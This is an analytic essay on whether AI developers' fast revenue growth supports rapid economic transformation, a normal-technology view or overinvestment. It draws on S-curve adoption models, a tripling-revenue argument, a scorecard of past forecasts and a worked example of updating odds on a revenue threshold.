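High AI revenue may not mean large benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in law and some other fields, competition turns productivity gains into an arms race. If two law firms on opposite sides of a case both buy an AI tool and file twice as many motions, the toolmaker earns more, but the clients may be no better off.

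Developers can also make good profits without transforming the economy. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, the podcaster Rob Wiblin reported that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year. He thought the whole industry might become profitable without superintelligence if the trends at the time lasted another couple of years.

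A crash would fit the normal-technology view just as well. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out that bubbles and monopolies are normal for new technologies. In Capitalisn't's *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan described an outcome in which the bubble bursts but people gradually find productive uses for AI over the next couple of decades.

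A view that allows for both a boom and a crash is hard to refute with financial figures. Only very fast and broad growth would count strongly against it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

### What overinvestment would look like

The overinvestment view makes clearer predictions. If it is right, sales growth should slow before revenue covers the cost of the data centres. Companies with idle capacity would then cut prices to fill it, and finally cancel orders for more capacity.

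Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the hyperscalers need $13–18 trillion of revenue over ten years to justify their investments. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), they discuss a comparison by Callum Williams of The Economist, in which several independent estimates cluster at $2.4–3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030. They call this five to six times current revenue, which implies that current revenue is about $500 billion. That is nearly three times June's end-user revenue, so they must be using a much broader definition.

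The growth required depends heavily on the definition. Revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year until the end of 2030 if it starts from $500 billion, and by 80–90% a year if it starts from $175 billion. Bernstein and Cummings allow that the companies may get there eventually, but a company with debts may not be able to wait. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble* (2025), Andy Wu warns that companies can end up underwater if AI grows fast but more slowly than they had hoped.

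EconoFact distinguishes two ways such a boom can end. In an overinvestment bust, useful products take longer than expected to appear, or a newer technology replaces the old one, as railways replaced canals. In a profitability bust, the economic gains are real but investors can't capture enough of them. AI use would be disappointing in an overinvestment bust, but in a profitability bust it could keep rising while prices and profits fell. The number of users is therefore weak evidence of whether investors will get their money back.

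Price cuts are ambiguous too. Parekh (2026), in *'Not So Fast' in AI*, reports that OpenAI cut a price and usage rose tenfold. Revenue goes up in that case unless the price fell by 90% or more. A developer may cut prices because its models have become cheaper to run or because it can't find enough customers, and its profit margins help show which. Anthropic's rising margins up to May suggest its costs were falling faster than its prices. Its third-quarter operating loss is less reassuring, though scarce compute contributed to it.

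Cancelled orders and falling chip rents would be better evidence of overbuilding. But Wiblin reported that the cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December, and Microsoft lowered its capex estimate because of late deliveries, neither of which suggests overbuilding.

But customers have complained about the cost. Evans (2026) says that Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget by the spring. He finds this unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in late 2025, before coding agents worked well.

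In March 2026 Thompson wrote that if any one figure undermined the bubble story, it was Anthropic's run rate, which had more than doubled in three months. That growth is strong evidence against the claim that nobody wants to pay for AI, but many people who see overinvestment don't make that claim. The investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Thompson interviewed, calls AI an incredibly important technology and its infrastructure a bubble. Wildeford takes the other side in *AI is probably not a bubble* but frames the question similarly, writing that customers clearly pay and that what matters is whether revenue can grow as fast as the infrastructure requires.

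### S-shaped adoption

The adoption of a product usually follows an S-shaped curve. Sales grow slowly in dollars at first, then quickly, and then level off when most likely customers have bought it. A common formula for the curve is:

revenue = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (year − midpoint)))

Here e is about 2.718, *s* sets the speed, and the midpoint is the year when revenue reaches half its ceiling. The percentage growth rate falls throughout, and at the midpoint it is half what it was at the start. The dollar increases keep getting larger until the midpoint, so someone who looks only at dollars will notice the slowdown late.

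One product's curve therefore can't produce steady exponential growth for long, but a series of curves can. The table shows three hypothetical products with ceilings of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Their midpoints are two years apart, and *s* is 2.

| Year | Chatbots | Coding agents | Office agents | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | $2 billion | $0.3 billion | $7 billion | – |
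| 2 | $9 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion | $23 billion | 3.3-fold |
| 3 | $10 billion | $50 billion | $18 billion | $78 billion | 3.4-fold |
| 4 | $10 billion | $88 billion | $119 billion | $217 billion | 2.8-fold |
| 5 | $10 billion | $98 billion | $500 billion | $608 billion | 2.8-fold |
| 6 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $881 billion | $991 billion | 1.6-fold |
| 7 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $982 billion | $1,092 billion | 1.1-fold |

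Total revenue roughly triples each year for four years, even though each product's growth is slowing throughout. In year 6 growth drops sharply because there is no fourth product. An analyst who fitted a constant growth rate in year 5 would have matched the earlier data very well but greatly overestimated later revenue.

Epoch AI's trend lines for OpenAI and Anthropic also fit closely, explaining 98–99% of the variation in the logarithm of revenue. That fit alone is little evidence of how many more products will follow.

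ChatGPT's user growth shows that a single slowdown, even a real one, can be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but took another year to reach 200 million. They present this as the usual pattern once curious early users run out. By 2025, however, it had about 800 million weekly users.

The same essay gives an example of slow adoption. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This partly supports the essay's view, since a better model had been available for months with little effect. But it also shows that one product change can remove a barrier very quickly, which is harder when the barrier is a law or a company's structure.

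### Epoch AI's six-year argument

You and Bye describe the usual path for technology companies as growth that slows from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and finally to 20–30%. They argue that if AI revenue keeps tripling instead, it will equal today's world economy in about six years. Either growth slows before then, or AI will have dramatically changed the economy. The calculation is:

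years = log(world economy ÷ AI revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If end-user AI revenue tripled every year from $175 billion, it would equal a world economy of $120 trillion in 5.9 years. Starting from the $105 billion earned by OpenAI and Anthropic would add only half a year. The growth rate matters far more, since doubling each year would take 9.4 years and growth of 50% a year would take 16.

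| Middle of year | Revenue if it triples every year | Compared with today's world economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $175 billion | 0.15% |
| 2027 | $525 billion | 0.4% |
| 2028 | $1.6 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2029 | $4.7 trillion | 4% |
| 2030 | $14 trillion | 12% |
| 2031 | $43 trillion | 35% |
| 2032 | $128 trillion | 106% |

The argument has consequences well before 2032, because AI revenue could keep tripling each year for two or three years without obvious effects on the wider economy, but hardly for four. In mid-2028, it would be slightly more than the $1.5 trillion that businesses outside China spend on software, so developers could no longer grow much just by replacing other software. Between 2028 and 2029, it would rise by $3.1 trillion, while the entire world economy adds about $3.6 trillion a year if it grows by 3%.

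The arithmetic is sound, but growth could slow and the economy could still change greatly. Parekh describes a calculation by an economist at the London School of Economics that an economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by less than 5% a year. That would be extraordinary for the whole world, yet AI revenue could have stopped tripling long before the economy doubled. Revenue could also level off at $500 billion, which would ruin many investors, or at $10 trillion, which would probably mean that AI does a large share of office work.

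AI revenue can rise without the economy producing more, but this gets harder as the sums grow. Businesses could not spend trillions of dollars more on AI without cutting other costs, producing more or making less profit, and any of these would be a large change at that scale.

### Better models or more users?

You and Bye think future revenue growth depends partly on what drives it. Growth from more people using existing models slows after a few years, while growth from better models lasts as long as the models keep improving and each improvement attracts new spending. Both have clearly contributed since 2022, but their effects are difficult to separate.

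Azhar finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, but this does not show how much of the revenue growth came from better models. If a customer paid $100 for last year's model and now pays $110 for the new one, all $110 counts as revenue from the new model. The improvement may have added only $10, or nothing if spending on the old model would have grown to $110 anyway.

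A period without good new models would be a better test. Anthropic came close to such a period in the summer of 2026, when its growth slowed sharply while OpenAI's accelerated with the help of new models. This suggests that each company's share of revenue depends largely on how good its models are. It is weaker evidence about the whole market, because the two companies' combined revenue still grew by 48% that quarter, and part of that growth could have come from wider use of existing tools.

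### How past revenue forecasts did

Until the summer of 2026, most forecasts of AI revenue were too low. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, and tripling again would have brought it to about $20 billion at the end of 2025. It reached $30 billion. One forecaster registered a prediction in December 2024 of about $17 billion, even with xAI included, though part of that error may have come from too low a starting figure for 2024. The same forecaster was somewhat too optimistic about AI's test scores. These errors run counter to the common belief that models do better on tests than in the market.

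The developers were also too cautious. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic projected growth of four times or less. OpenAI is heading for about 2.7 times and Anthropic for about 11 times.

SemiAnalysis' *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* made a better forecast in early 2026, that Anthropic would add more revenue than OpenAI, with its growth limited mainly by its supply of compute. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* correctly predicted that data centres would be delayed while AI adoption rose rapidly.

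Epoch AI's analysis also shows how an apparent slowdown can mislead. Early in 2026, it found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed since July 2025, from tenfold to sevenfold a year. From $9 billion in December, revenue would have reached about $28 billion by the end of July at the sevenfold pace, or about $34 billion at the tenfold pace. It actually reached $65 billion, as the apparent slowdown was followed by the fastest growth in the company's history.

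In the summer, forecasts went from underestimating revenue growth to overestimating it. Wiblin calculated that naively extrapolating Anthropic's recent growth, about 85-fold a year, would bring its revenue to the size of the world economy in early 2028. At that pace, its run rate would have risen from $47 billion in May to roughly $100 billion by the end of July. He treated the calculation as an illustration, but he also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for more than $200 billion by the end of 2026. They had about $130 billion in late autumn. The AI Futures Project's August model also assumed faster growth than occurred in the autumn.

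| Forecast | Expected | Actual or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic | $20 billion run rate | $30 billion |
| Registered forecast for the end of 2025, including xAI | $17 billion run rate | $30.5 billion |
| OpenAI's budget for 2026 | 2.2-fold growth | about 2.7-fold |
| Anthropic's projection for 2026 | fourfold growth or less | about 11-fold |
| Podcast forecast for the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic | over $200 billion run rate | about $130 billion in late autumn |

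Forecasters seem to have relied too heavily on the most recent growth rate, which made their forecasts too low before the spring of 2026 and too high after it. This record is a reason to use wide ranges, not to raise every forecast, but it does count against sceptics who predicted weak demand, such as Storm. Narayanan and Kapoor made no revenue forecast, so they can't be scored.

### How much one revenue figure should change someone's mind

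Take a hypothetical test: whether OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate is above $300 billion in August 2027. Suppose the rapid-transformation view gives this a 60% chance and a slower view gives it 20%. Both percentages are invented. Evidence changes the odds between two views by the ratio of the chances they gave it:

new odds = old odds × (60% ÷ 20%) = old odds × 3

Someone who thought the two views equally likely would raise their probability of rapid transformation from 50% to 75%, or from odds of 1:1 to 3:1. Someone who began at 20%, or odds of 1:4, would move to odds of 3:4, or about 43%, and would still think the slower view more likely.

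If revenue stays below $300 billion, the odds of the rapid view halve, because that outcome has a 40% chance under the rapid view and an 80% chance under the slower one. The person who began at 50% would fall to 33%. A miss is weaker evidence than a hit because it is plausible even under the rapid view.

The result depends on the two percentages. The combined run rate would have to grow about threefold a year from late autumn to reach $300 billion in August. At its late-autumn pace of two- to threefold a year, it would reach between about $220 billion and just under $300 billion. A supporter of the normal-technology view who expects coding agents to keep spreading might give $300 billion a 40% chance. The ratio would then be only 1.5, and the person who started at 50% would move to 60%.

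It would also be a mistake to multiply the odds by three for each new revenue figure, because that would count the same growth several times. If the run rate is $300 billion in August and $310 billion in September, the September figure adds almost no evidence, because anyone who had seen August's would have expected it.

### Where the views part

A combined run rate of $200–350 billion in August 2027 would do little to show which view is right. It could come from coding agents spreading to more companies, from the early stages of rapid transformation, or from growth that is impressive but too slow to repay the debt taken on to support it. A figure above $500 billion would mean almost fivefold growth in a year from a very large base, which slow diffusion doesn't easily explain. A figure below $150 billion would mean that growth had nearly stopped, which would favour the overinvestment view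 and count against forecasts of continued explosive growth, though AI could still be advancing inside the laboratories.

The differences are clearer by the end of 2030. The next table gives boundaries for the whole industry's end-user revenue. These are rough inferences from the figures above, since the people who hold these views have mostly not named any.

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Rapid transformation | Normal technology | Overinvestment |
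|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1 trillion | Amodei's slower path has failed | Fits easily | Strongly supported |
| $1–2.4 trillion | Possible, but later than most forecasts | Fits | Supported for the largest plans |
| $2.4–5 trillion | Fits Amodei's slower path | Faster than expected, but possible | Mostly wrong, unless costs have risen too |
| Above $5 trillion | Fits | Very hard to defend | Wrong, unless spending has grown even faster |

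The $5 trillion boundary is a tenth of world wages. To earn that much from businesses at the 10% price in the earlier example, developers would need AI to be part of every working hour in the world. More plausibly, they would charge much more per hour because AI did the work itself. Either would be a far greater change than Narayanan and Kapoor expect in so few years.

The overinvestment view depends less on the level of revenue than the other two views do, because it also depends on spending, which can change. Revenue of $1.5 trillion in 2030 might be enough to justify the investment if the hyperscalers halve their capex in 2027, but $3 trillion might be too little if they double it.

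If AI revenue fell between $1 trillion and $5 trillion, its source would be more useful than the total for telling the views apart. If programming still dominated at $1 trillion, as it does in Ramp's data today, AI would have changed one occupation profoundly and most others only a little. If the same revenue were spread across law, finance, medicine and administration within four years, that would be much stronger evidence that institutions were adapting to AI faster than they did to electricity.
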